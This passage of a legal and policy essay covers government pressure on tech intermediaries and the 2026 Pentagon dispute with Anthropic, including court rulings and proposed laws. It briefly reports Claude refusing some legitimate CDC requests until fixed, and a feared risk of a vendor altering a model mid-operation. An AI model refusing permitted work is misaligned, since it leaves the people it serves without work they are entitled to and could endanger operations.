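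The FCC licenses local television stations. Nexstar, which owns dozens of them and wanted the commission's approval for a $6.2 billion takeover of a rival, announced within hours that its ABC stations would stop showing Kimmel's program. ABC then suspended the program. Nexstar said it had not spoken to the FCC before deciding, and Carr denied threatening anyone. Viewers canceled subscriptions to Disney, ABC's parent company, hundreds of entertainers protested, and the Republican senator Ted Cruz compared Carr's words to a mobster's. Kimmel returned to ABC after six days and to Nexstar's stations later that week.

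Cloud companies have faced similar demands. In late November 2010, WikiLeaks began publishing American diplomatic cables from servers it rented from Amazon. Staff of Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Homeland Security Committee, asked Amazon about it. Within about a day, Amazon had stopped hosting the site. Lieberman praised the decision and urged other companies to do the same. Amazon denied that a government inquiry was the reason, saying WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service by publishing material it didn't own. WikiLeaks was soon back online from Europe.

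Amazon's removal of Parler, a social network popular with conservatives, looks similar but seems to have been the company's own choice. After Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol on January 6, 2021, Amazon told Parler it would suspend its account the following Sunday night. Amazon said it had sent Parler reports of 98 posts encouraging violence over several weeks, and that Parler had no effective way of dealing with them. Google and Apple removed the app from their stores the same weekend. Parler sued Amazon, alleging breach of contract and violations of competition law. A federal judge in Seattle, Barbara Rothstein, refused to order Amazon to restore the service, and Parler stayed offline for about five weeks until it found a smaller host.

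Parler could hardly have brought a First Amendment claim, because the amendment restrains the government and Amazon is a private company. Amazon may have had good reasons to drop Parler, but it could take a network with millions of users offline over a weekend. An official who wants to silence a network could try to get a company with that power to do it.

### Missouri's letters about a ranking of presidents

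In July 2025, Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote directly to the chatbot makers Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Meta rather than to their suppliers. A conservative media group had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents "from best to worst, specifically in regards to antisemitism", and several put Trump last. In his letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) argued that this disregarded objective facts, such as Trump's decision to move the American embassy in Israel to Jerusalem.

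Bailey cited Missouri's law against deceptive business practices and suggested that Microsoft might lose a federal "safe harbor" if its chatbot's answers were biased. Biden's staff had said they were reviewing the same immunity. Bailey asked for the company's "voluntary compliance" with four requests, including one for all documents on why the chatbot had ranked Trump unfavorably.

The threat about immunity was weak because the federal law in question doesn't require political neutrality, and a state official can't take its protection away. The consumer protection argument is better in principle, because a company that advertised a neutral chatbot while secretly training it to favor one party might be deceiving its customers. But a ranking of presidents on antisemitism is an opinion, and one such answer is weak evidence of how the company trained the model.

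Bailey's office may also have wrongly accused Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, of ranking Trump last. The letter says that three of the six chatbots did so, including Copilot, but the office's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump* names the three as ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini.

In Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, the law professor Genevieve Lakier said *Vullo* had settled that an attorney general may enforce consumer law but may not use the threat of enforcement to change how a chatbot talks about the president. Another law professor, Evelyn Douek, told Platformer the rule might make no difference if companies would rather appease officials than oppose them. A demand for documents can also turn up embarrassing emails, even if a court would reject the original complaint. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft either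 declined to comment or didn't reply.

Little seems to have come of the letters. No lawsuit followed, according to FIRE's *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech*, and Bailey left that September for a senior post at the FBI. His office could have gone further by issuing a civil investigative demand, a formal order for information. It had done so two weeks before the letters, when it opened an investigation of Google and Meta over gun-related posts, as it announced in *Attorney General Bailey Issues A Demand Letter To Google And Meta* (2025). No public evidence shows whether any of the four companies changed its chatbot's answers after receiving the letters.

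Other attorneys general have since concentrated on children. In August 2025, 44 of them, from both parties, sent AI companies a letter about child safety through the National Association of Attorneys General (2025). In October 2026, eight states, not including Missouri, were suing or preparing to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT's safety, according to *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026). Four of the eight accuse the company of consumer fraud under the kind of law that Bailey cited, but over medical advice and self-harm instead of politics.

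### How exposed compute providers are

Pressure worked fastest when the supplier had little to lose. Visa could do without Backpage's fees, and Lloyd's could do without the NRA's business. Small AI developers are similarly vulnerable, since few cloud companies would risk a dispute with the government over one of them. The largest developers' suppliers have more to lose. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, which owned about 27% of OpenAI. Amazon and Google have both invested billions in Anthropic. Such suppliers have nearly as much reason to defend their customers as a newspaper has to defend its reporters. But when chips are scarce, a cloud company can quickly rent them to someone else, which makes even a large customer easier to replace.

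Officials also did better when the supplier needed something from them. Nexstar wanted approval for a merger, and Lockton wanted to keep its license. Compute providers depend on officials in the same way for export licenses and federal contracts. An official may not need formal authority. Dart had none over the card companies. In another case, cited by the Second Circuit, a New York borough president got a billboard company to take down a church's message, partly by mentioning the "substantial economic benefits" the company derived from its billboards in the borough.

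Kimmel's return suggests that publicity helps the target. Carr made his threat on a podcast, millions of people noticed when the program went off the air, and Disney could see subscribers leaving. Customers would notice just as quickly if a cloud company shut down a popular chatbot. They would probably not notice if the company put a developer last in line for new chips, or passed on a hint that blander answers would avoid trouble. A government that wanted to influence a chatbot through its supplier would have good reason to prefer these less visible methods.

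When officials pressed Silverstein to drop certain books, he could return those titles and keep selling the rest. A compute provider can't remove one kind of answer from a model it can't inspect. It can only cut off the developer or threaten to, which is a disproportionate response to a complaint about how a model ranks presidents. An official with a complaint like Bailey's will therefore usually do better to write to the developer directly. Pressing the supplier becomes more useful once the developer has refused, and the 2026 pressure on Anthropic's suppliers, which the next section covers, came after such a refusal.

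The effect of pressure also depends on the target's alternatives. WikiLeaks found another host within days and Parler within weeks, because a website runs on ordinary servers. A developer of large models has far fewer providers to choose from. In this respect, pressure on compute providers is more dangerous than pressure on web hosts, even if the providers' stake in the largest developers makes them more likely to resist.

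### Why a developer would struggle to prove it

Suppose that a cloud company cancels a developer's contract a week after a senator calls about the developer's chatbot. The timing would be better evidence than anything the plaintiffs had in *Murthy*. If a platform already removes 30% of posts on some subject, it may well have removed any particular one without being asked. If a cloud company cancels 1% of its AI customers' contracts a year, the chance that it would happen to cancel this one in this week is about

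0.01 ÷ 52 ≈ 0.02%.

But that figure holds only if nothing else happened that week. An event that upsets a senator often upsets the company too. After the attack on the Capitol, at least one member of Congress publicly urged technology companies to act against Parler. A judge who looked only at the dates might have blamed her for Amazon's action against Parler, which Amazon attributed to 98 violent posts and the televised attack.

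The company's executives are the best witnesses to any pressure from officials, but they have strong reasons to deny it. Visa, Amazon and Nexstar all said they had decided on their own. Admitting to pressure would annoy the official and embarrass the company, and it might not help the developer much, because a court can order the official to stop but generally can't make the supplier take the customer back. Posner disbelieved Visa's denial because he had its internal emails. A plaintiff usually gets such emails only after a judge has allowed the case to proceed.

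Officials rarely say openly that they have pressed a company to act against speech, but Attorney General Pam Bondi did so in October 2025. She said that her department had demanded that Apple remove ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, and that Apple had done so. The app's developer sued in December and relied on her statement as evidence.

Cases against federal officials are even harder because damages are generally unavailable. The NRA could seek damages from Vullo because a federal statute allows such suits against state officials. No equivalent statute covers federal officials, and in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) the Supreme Court refused to let people sue them for damages over retaliation for speech. A developer would have to ask for an injunction, which requires proof that the harm is continuing or likely to recur. A lost contract may meet that standard, but a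 developer that quietly retrained its model after a warning probably could not, because it would have to argue that the official is still threatening it after it made the change he wanted.

As a remedy, FIRE proposes requiring federal officials to disclose their communications with online services about moderating content. This requirement would have exposed most of the exchanges in *Murthy* as they happened. It would need broader wording to cover compute, since an official who calls a cloud company about a customer's chip supply could say that he never mentioned content.

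## The 2026 US actions against Anthropic and its suppliers

In February 2026, the US government publicly put pressure on Anthropic, a leading AI developer, through its suppliers. Anthropic wanted to rule out two military uses of its Claude models. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to be free to use Claude for anything lawful. When Anthropic refused to allow this, the defense secretary told every military contractor to stop doing business with it. Those contractors include the companies that supply Anthropic's computing power.

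### The demand for "all lawful uses"

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, as Judge Rita Lin recounts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses".

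Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, which barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. Both restrictions were only contract terms. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the military was using Claude.

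The Pentagon thought a supplier should not impose rules beyond those in the law. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception. Michael was also troubled by a report that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Press accounts connected the incident to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the military's use of Claude in that operation.

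On February 24, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and gave him three days to accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon or its affiliates. Alternatively, he said, he might force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both too risky to use and essential to the military. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

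### A ban that reached the data centers

The next afternoon, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The Pentagon itself had up to six months to stop using Claude.

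The ban threatened Anthropic's computing power because it rents most of it from military contractors. Its main cloud suppliers are Amazon and Google, and in November 2025 it agreed to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft, running on Nvidia chips. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Because renting out servers and selling chips are commercial activities, Hegseth's post, taken literally, required Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which dominate the cloud market, to choose between Anthropic and the military. If all three had chosen the military, Anthropic could hardly have found enough chips elsewhere to keep Claude running.

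The formal notice that Anthropic received on March 4 was much narrower. It excluded the company from supplying products or services for the Pentagon's national security systems, as a contractor or subcontractor. The Justice Department later told Lin's court that contractors could still use Claude for commercial work and for other federal agencies, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a note from the law firm Wiley. The Justice Department also said the designation didn't stop a contractor from using Claude under a general license to write software for a military system, although the Pentagon could forbid that separately. The notice did not prevent cloud companies from renting chips to Anthropic.

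Microsoft said its lawyers had concluded that the designation still allowed it to offer Claude to every customer except the Pentagon. Google and Amazon soon said much the same about their own cloud services. None of the three cut Anthropic off, and Microsoft filed a court brief supporting it.

The three companies did not give in to pressure, which is fairly weak evidence against critics of compute controls, who expect suppliers to give in. The companies had to wait only a few days before the formal notice gave them a lawful way to keep both customers. They also had far more at stake in Anthropic than suppliers usually have in a small developer. The outcome might have been different if a statute had clearly authorized the wider ban.

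No statute authorized Hegseth's ban. The government's lawyers conceded this in court and didn't defend the ban, but Hegseth never withdrew it, and at a hearing in March the lawyers refused to agree to an order blocking it. Lin noted that the Pentagon has broad freedom to choose its contractors, so it could have enforced the ban by quietly giving future work to companies that had dropped Anthropic.

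Other customers were more nervous than the cloud companies. More than 100 businesses asked Anthropic what the government's actions meant for them. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with the military. Anthropic estimated that the measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" if they stayed in force. Even at $2 billion, the loss would be about 20 times as much as the Pentagon agreement could bring in per year:

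$2 billion ÷ ($200 million ÷ 2) = 20.

The estimate is Anthropic's own, but it gives an idea of how much leverage the government gained by going beyond its contract with the company. Anthropic could easily afford to lose the Pentagon's business, but it would be much harder to afford losing the business of everyone who wanted to keep the Pentagon as a customer.

Lin temporarily blocked the measures on March 26. The administration then removed the labels and let agencies and contractors keep using Claude, according to Broadband Breakfast.

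### Two laws on supply chain risk

Hegseth had made two formal designations on March 3 under different laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. It filed both cases on March 9. Lin reviewed the designation under the older law, section 3252, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban. The other designation was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges under that law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

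Section 3252 lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier if there is a risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it, or otherwise subvert it. Lin ruled on August 27 that Anthropic didn't fit this definition. She wrote that the law is about covert acts and that Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She thought the government's reading would turn any vendor that asked probing questions or bargained stubbornly into a potential adversary of the United States.

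She also found that the Pentagon had skipped several safeguards in the law and its own regulations. Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they wouldn't work, but his letters to the committees didn't explain this. An intelligence official was supposed to assess the risk, but Michael did it instead, in a four-page memo he finished three days after Hegseth had announced the result. Michael was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time.

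The 2018 law is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its use. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow, so neither word requires a bad motive. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in the case, objects that this turns a law against foreign cyber espionage into a way for the government to coerce its contractors.

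| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 | Supply chain act of 2018 |
| Other measures reviewed | Trump's order to agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial activity | None |
| Does the law require hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
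| Lack of advance notice | Violated due process | Justified by urgency, and any error was harmless |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The two courts don't necessarily disagree about the statutes. Bot Mutiny reports that Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. Anthropic could therefore be a supply chain risk under one law but not the other.

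The two courts looked at Anthropic's control over Claude differently. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government stopped disputing this and argued instead that Anthropic might plant something harmful in a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests every new model and decides when to install it. The D.C. Circuit considered it enough that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version. The military can't keep using an old model forever without falling behind.

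### Speech or a refused contract term

Both courts accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's public statements about AI safety and that the Pentagon's action hurt the company. They disagreed about whether the statements caused the action.

In the long extract published by Reason, Katsas relied mainly on the order of events. Anthropic had called for limits on military AI since its founding, and the Pentagon gave it a large contract anyway. In January 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for safeguards on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. The Pentagon acted against Anthropic only after the company rejected the contract term. Katsas acknowledged the "pungent" language in Hegseth's post but found that the post was mostly about the refusal to allow all lawful uses.

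Lin relied on the Pentagon's own statements. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk increased when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and increased further when it began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Anthropic had restricted military uses of Claude for two years while the Pentagon praised its work and gave it security clearances. Lin found no mention of a supply chain risk before newspapers reported the dispute.

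Amodei's statement of February 26 was both a public criticism and a refusal of the contract term, so the timing alone can't settle the question. Hegseth's threat is more informative because he made it two days earlier, in a private meeting, and said Anthropic could avoid the designation by accepting the term. This supports Katsas's view, although journalists had been covering the dispute for weeks by then.

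The government later said in a filing in Lin's court that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic would have been punished even if it had signed. If so, Anthropic's refusal of the term can't fully explain the punishment.

An email that Michael sent Amodei on March 4, the day after the designation, helps both sides. "I think we are very close here," he wrote about the contract. He is unlikely to have written this to a company he really suspected of planning sabotage, and Lin treated the email as evidence that the security rationale was a pretext. But the email also suggests that the Pentagon still mainly wanted Anthropic to sign, as Katsas's account implies. Lin answered that officials could have meant to punish Anthropic publicly and then quietly make a deal.

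The legal tests also differed. Lin required the government to prove that it would have done the same thing if Anthropic had said nothing in public. Katsas asked whether Anthropic had proved that its speech caused the exclusion. When the evidence is mixed, the side with the burden of proof is more likely to lose.

The refused term is a reasonable explanation for removing Claude from military systems, but a poor one for Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity or for Trump's order, which led the Federal Housing Finance Agency to stop using Claude too. Only Lin's case included those wider measures. Each court may therefore have been right about some of the government's actions, though they can't both be right about why Hegseth made the two designations on March 3.

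### The Pentagon's reasons and the dissent

Nobody in either case denied that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier. Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The government replied that this wouldn't be enough, because other contractors build Claude into the products they sell to the military. Checking every such use would have been slow and uncertain, and the D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could instead end the military's use of Claude entirely.

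The worry that a model might refuse an order also has some basis. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A similar refusal in a military operation could lead to deaths. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a vendor's ability to withhold or alter critical technology can be dangerous even if the vendor doesn't intend sabotage. The institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, also argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public.

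That is a good argument for buying from someone else and for telling contractors to do the same in their military work. Neither step requires calling the company an adversary, as section 3252 does, or forbidding a cloud provider from renting chips to it.

The D.C. Circuit had already given military needs heavy weight in April, when it refused to suspend the designation during the case. It contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing how the Pentagon gets AI in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A developer that depends on investors and rented chips may not survive a long case if courts treat its losses this way.

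Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the September ruling. She read "manipulate" in the 2018 law as covering only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, because it appears alongside words such as "sabotage". She thought Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Because she thought the law didn't authorize the designation, she didn't address the First Amendment.

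On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Law360 also reports that Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians were among those who filed briefs urging a rehearing. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

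By November 20, the full court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that day that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Both rulings stand in the meantime, so the designation under the 2018 law is in force and the one under section 3252 is not.

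### The June export directive

While these cases were under way, the government used a different power against two of Anthropic's models. On June 12, 2026, it issued an export directive covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led to a worldwide shutdown of both. It lifted the directive on June 30.

The directive affected far more people than the Pentagon's designation, which kept Claude out of one department's systems but left it available to everyone else. The shutdown took two models away from customers who had no connection to the military. Export law covers software and technical information as well as goods, and sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. A developer that can't reliably tell which of its users are foreign may find it safest to switch a model off for everyone.

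An export order addressed to the developer can also work even if no cloud company cooperates. Hegseth's ban would have stopped Claude only if Amazon, Google and Microsoft had obeyed it, and they had reasons not to. The government therefore doesn't need to control a developer's chips to take its models offline, at least for a few weeks.

Anthropic got its first court order against the Pentagon's measures in 27 days, which was fast for a lawsuit but longer than the whole shutdown. Ordinary judicial review also doesn't cover most case-by-case export decisions. While a company's newest products are offline, officials have a chance to obtain commitments that they might not be able to impose by law. That doesn't show that officials used the June directive to influence what the models said about politics, and the directive prescribed no political stance.

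### How far the Pentagon's demand was from a political test

The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on how it could use Claude. It didn't ask Anthropic to change the model's political answers, and Anthropic could have agreed without changing what Claude said about immigration or the president. Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's politics, and Lin found that they had retaliated against its speech, but that speech came from Anthropic and its chief executive, not from Claude. Lin left open whether the government had also discriminated against Anthropic's viewpoint, so neither court decided whether officials may punish a developer for the views its model expresses.

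The D.C. Circuit's definitions could still matter in a dispute over content. Suppose the Pentagon wants a chatbot that answers questions from soldiers' families about a war but never mentions civilian deaths. A developer has trained its model to answer such questions truthfully and refuses to change it. The developer controls how the model operates by training it, and the model does not do what the customer wants. On a broad reading of the majority's definitions, that could count as manipulating a product to deny its function.

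The Pentagon would also have to show a risk to national security, which would be much harder than it was with weapons. It could refuse to buy the chatbot. But if it also designated the developer a supply chain risk, the developer would have a better First Amendment claim than Anthropic had in Washington, because the refused contract term would itself be about what the model says.

The 2018 law also limits what officials can do with a designation. They can remove a product from the government's supply chain, but they can't take away a company's chips or private customers. The wider ban threatened both, and the government couldn't defend it in court.

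A designation can affect more business than it legally covers. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that government contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The designation doesn't require that, but a contractor may find it cheaper to drop Claude than to prove that its military work didn't use it.

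## Legal limits that could keep a compute check out of content

Much of the Anthropic dispute depended on how statutes were worded, such as how broadly to read "manipulate". A legislature can therefore do a lot to limit a compute law to safety by drafting it carefully, although each limit it might write can fail.

### Limits on what officials may test for

An agency given a closed list of hazards may test only for the dangers on it. If the list were like the one in California's SB 53, the agency couldn't start testing for disinformation without a new law. Federal courts might enforce such a list strictly. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it claims a power of great economic or political importance, and Mark and Scher expect that doctrine to apply to government approval of AI models.

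A closed list fails if officials can interpret one of its words too broadly, as they could with "deceive" in the superintelligence bill. It can also leave out a danger nobody foresaw. Mark and Scher want agencies to have flexible powers because they fear ordinary rulemaking is too slow for AI. One compromise would let an agency add a hazard for six months, with the addition lapsing unless Congress passed a law to keep it.

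A numerical trigger, such as 10²⁶ operations, stops officials from choosing companies by their politics, unless officials can also choose the number. Suppose five developers have trained models with 3, 5, 8, 20 and 40 times 10²⁵ operations, and an official dislikes the third developer's chatbot. Lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 7 × 10²⁵ would add only that developer. Louisiana's newspaper tax worked in much the same way. Congress could prevent this by fixing the number in the statute, or by allowing changes only on set dates and by a published formula. But the number only determines which models officials test, not which questions they use.

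The law could expressly ban viewpoint conditions and allow content tests only for the hazards on the closed list. A ban on all content conditions would go too far, since a test for nerve gas recipes also depends on content. An agency might still get around the viewpoint ban with a neutral-sounding test, such as one for "accuracy" on disputed subjects. Federal regulators later adopted the fairness doctrine even though the 1927 radio law had banned censorship.

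Another legal limit has worked better. In 1988, Congress barred presidents from using their emergency economic powers to restrict trade in books, films and other informational materials. When President Trump used those powers against TikTok in 2020, a federal judge in Washington relied on the 1988 law to block his ban on new downloads.

### Limits on data and secrecy

Customer verification would give the government a list of the customers training large models, with their addresses and owners. A limit on sharing would stop the tax authority or a hostile prosecutor from using that list for other purposes, but such limits tend to fail in emergencies. American law required census answers to stay confidential until the Second War Powers Act of 1942 suspended that requirement. The next year, the Census Bureau gave the Treasury the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area.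 A safer rule would make cloud companies keep the records themselves and delete them after a year or two, so that a later government couldn't reuse them.

Requiring officials to write down and publish every order would stop them from secretly attaching political conditions to a license. Written reasons are less useful if officials can compose them after deciding. In Anthropic's case, the Pentagon finished its risk memo three days after Hegseth had announced the result. Agencies also have good reasons to keep some details secret, such as how a model helped with a pathogen. A law could let them withhold those details but require them to publish which of the listed hazards the model had failed on.

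Publication does not help a developer whose cloud company cuts off its access to chips after a private request from an official. A law could require the official to notify the developer within, say, three days, but exceptions for national security could easily defeat this rule. The FBI can demand customer records from phone and internet companies by letter, and for years nearly all of these letters barred the company from telling the customer.

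### Courts, lawsuits and expiry dates

If courts reviewed the order quickly and the government had to justify it, a developer would have a chance to get its computing power back. But even quick review may be too slow for a business. Anthropic needed 27 days to get its first court order against the Pentagon's measures, and a company earning $100 million a month would lose about $90 million in that time. The law could reduce that loss by letting the developer keep its computing power until a judge rules, unless the agency swears that the danger is immediate, though this exception would tempt officials to call every danger immediate.

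None of these limits would stop an official from making a threat over the telephone. In June 2026, Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would let people sue over such threats. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *JAWBONE Act* (2026), mentions broadcasters, interactive computer services and "providers of speech-enabling artificial intelligence systems" as companies that need protection from pressure. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Wyden Introduce Legislation to Guard First Amendment Speech Rights*, its supporters range from the American Civil Liberties Union to Americans for Tax Reform.

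The bill deals with most of the obstacles that defeated earlier plaintiffs. The R Street Institute explains that a plaintiff could win even if the threat had no effect, which would avoid the problem of proof in *Murthy*. Federal officials and agencies could owe compensation, though not punitive damages. AEI's *The JAWBONE Act* describes a portal where officials would also have to log certain communications with the companies. A developer might learn from the log that an official had contacted its cloud provider.

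But the bill would probably protect a developer's cloud provider better than a company that only sells it chips. The Communications Act, which the bill would amend, defines an interactive computer service broadly enough to include most companies that let many customers use their servers, but a company that only sells chips probably wouldn't qualify. The Cato Institute notes that the bill also exempts lawful investigations, and officials often apply pressure by opening one. Missouri's attorney general presented his letters about the ranking of presidents as consumer protection.

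On the same day, Representative Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican, introduced a House bill that is narrower in some ways and broader in others. It would let Americans sue federal employees who push an AI provider to change a model's answers, training data or parameters because of viewpoint, according to the Office of Rep. Harriet Hageman's *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship* (2026). It covers officials who "encourage" a change, while the JAWBONE Act requires coercion or attempted coercion. Encouragement would be much easier to prove, but an official who reported a false answer about a polling date might also risk a lawsuit. EFF supports the idea behind the JAWBONE Act but warns against treating all contact between officials and companies as coercion. R Street suggests adding a communications log to Hageman's bill, which relies entirely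 on lawsuits.

An expiry date would make Congress vote again before officials could keep using the controls. Expiry dates on surveillance powers have a mixed record. Congress let the FBI's expanded power to collect business records under the Patriot Act lapse in March 2020, when the two chambers couldn't agree on terms, but it renewed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Renewal is likely when officials can say that expiry would leave the country exposed to attack, as they surely would about AI-designed weapons. The debate can still produce new limits, provided Congress first gets an honest account of how officials used the power.

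### Montana's Right to Compute Act and its successors

Some states have tried a more general limit. Governor Greg Gianforte signed the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) on April 16, 2025, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations* (2025). The act requires government restrictions on owning or using computational resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This wording comes from strict scrutiny. The act covers hardware, software, networks and almost anything else that helps people compute. Its definition of a government action includes a "condition, test, permit, or administrative practice", so it would apply to the license terms that critics of compute controls fear.

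If a Montana agency required a data center operator to cut off any chatbot that criticized the state's immigration policy, the requirement would almost certainly fail, because the agency could hardly name a compelling interest. The agency might do better if it said the chatbot was misleading people, since the act counts "addressing conduct that deceives or defrauds the public" as a compelling interest. It would still have to show that no less restrictive measure would work.

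A safety duty would face the same test. The act names four compelling interests: risk policies for AI that controls critical infrastructure, deception and fraud, harm from deepfakes and other synthetic content, and nuisances from data centers. Two concern content, and none mentions biological weapons. The list isn't closed, and any judge would accept that preventing mass deaths is compelling. But officials would have difficulty proving that a license was "demonstrably necessary" against a kind of attack that has never happened. The act could therefore block a cautious safety rule as well as a political one, and its list gives more support to officials who want to regulate deceptive content than to those worried about pathogens.

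The act also has gaps unrelated to the test. It binds only state and local government, so it wouldn't affect federal export licenses or the Pentagon. It applies to measures that a government entity has "enacted", which excludes informal pressure such as a phone call. It doesn't specify who may sue or what they could recover. Because it is an ordinary statute, a later legislature can pass a content rule that overrides it. The act claims to draw on the property and free expression clauses of Montana's constitution, which would bind the legislature, but the courts decide what those clauses mean.

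New Hampshire considered a stronger version, a constitutional amendment that would have bound future legislatures. The House rejected it in January 2026 after a committee voted 17–0 against it, according to Cornerstone's *CACR6*. The House then passed the New Hampshire General Court's *Right to Compute Act* (2026), an ordinary bill that closely follows Montana's but adds a right to privacy. The Senate sent the bill for further study in May, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *HB1124* (2026).

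The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, which a House committee has approved, would restrict cities and state agencies but expressly exempt the legislature. It would also make protecting minors and vulnerable people from "harmful content generated by artificial intelligence systems" a compelling interest. The Reason Foundation's *Ohio House Bill 392 would clarify the right to compute* (2025) supports the bill but warns that this provision could allow laws that punish an AI company for what its users do, and asks for a clearer definition. An agency could also cite "harmful content" to justify rules on what a chatbot tells teenagers about sex or religion.

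*Right to Compute Explained*, by Barkley and Chinault, says right-to-compute laws protect people from having to ask the government for permission to develop and use AI. That aim would count against a safety license too, so supporters of these laws are not trying to separate safety rules from speech rules. Critics think the laws mainly help data center companies. *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (Route Fifty, May 2026) covered a study by the Local Solutions Support Center, a group that defends local government. The study found right-to-compute bills in four states, apparently based on a model from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group. Leslie Zellers, who co-leads the center's legal team, argues that a right to compute ends where governments have legitimate reasons to regulate AI, such as protecting older people from scams.

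### Purpose limits in current federal bills

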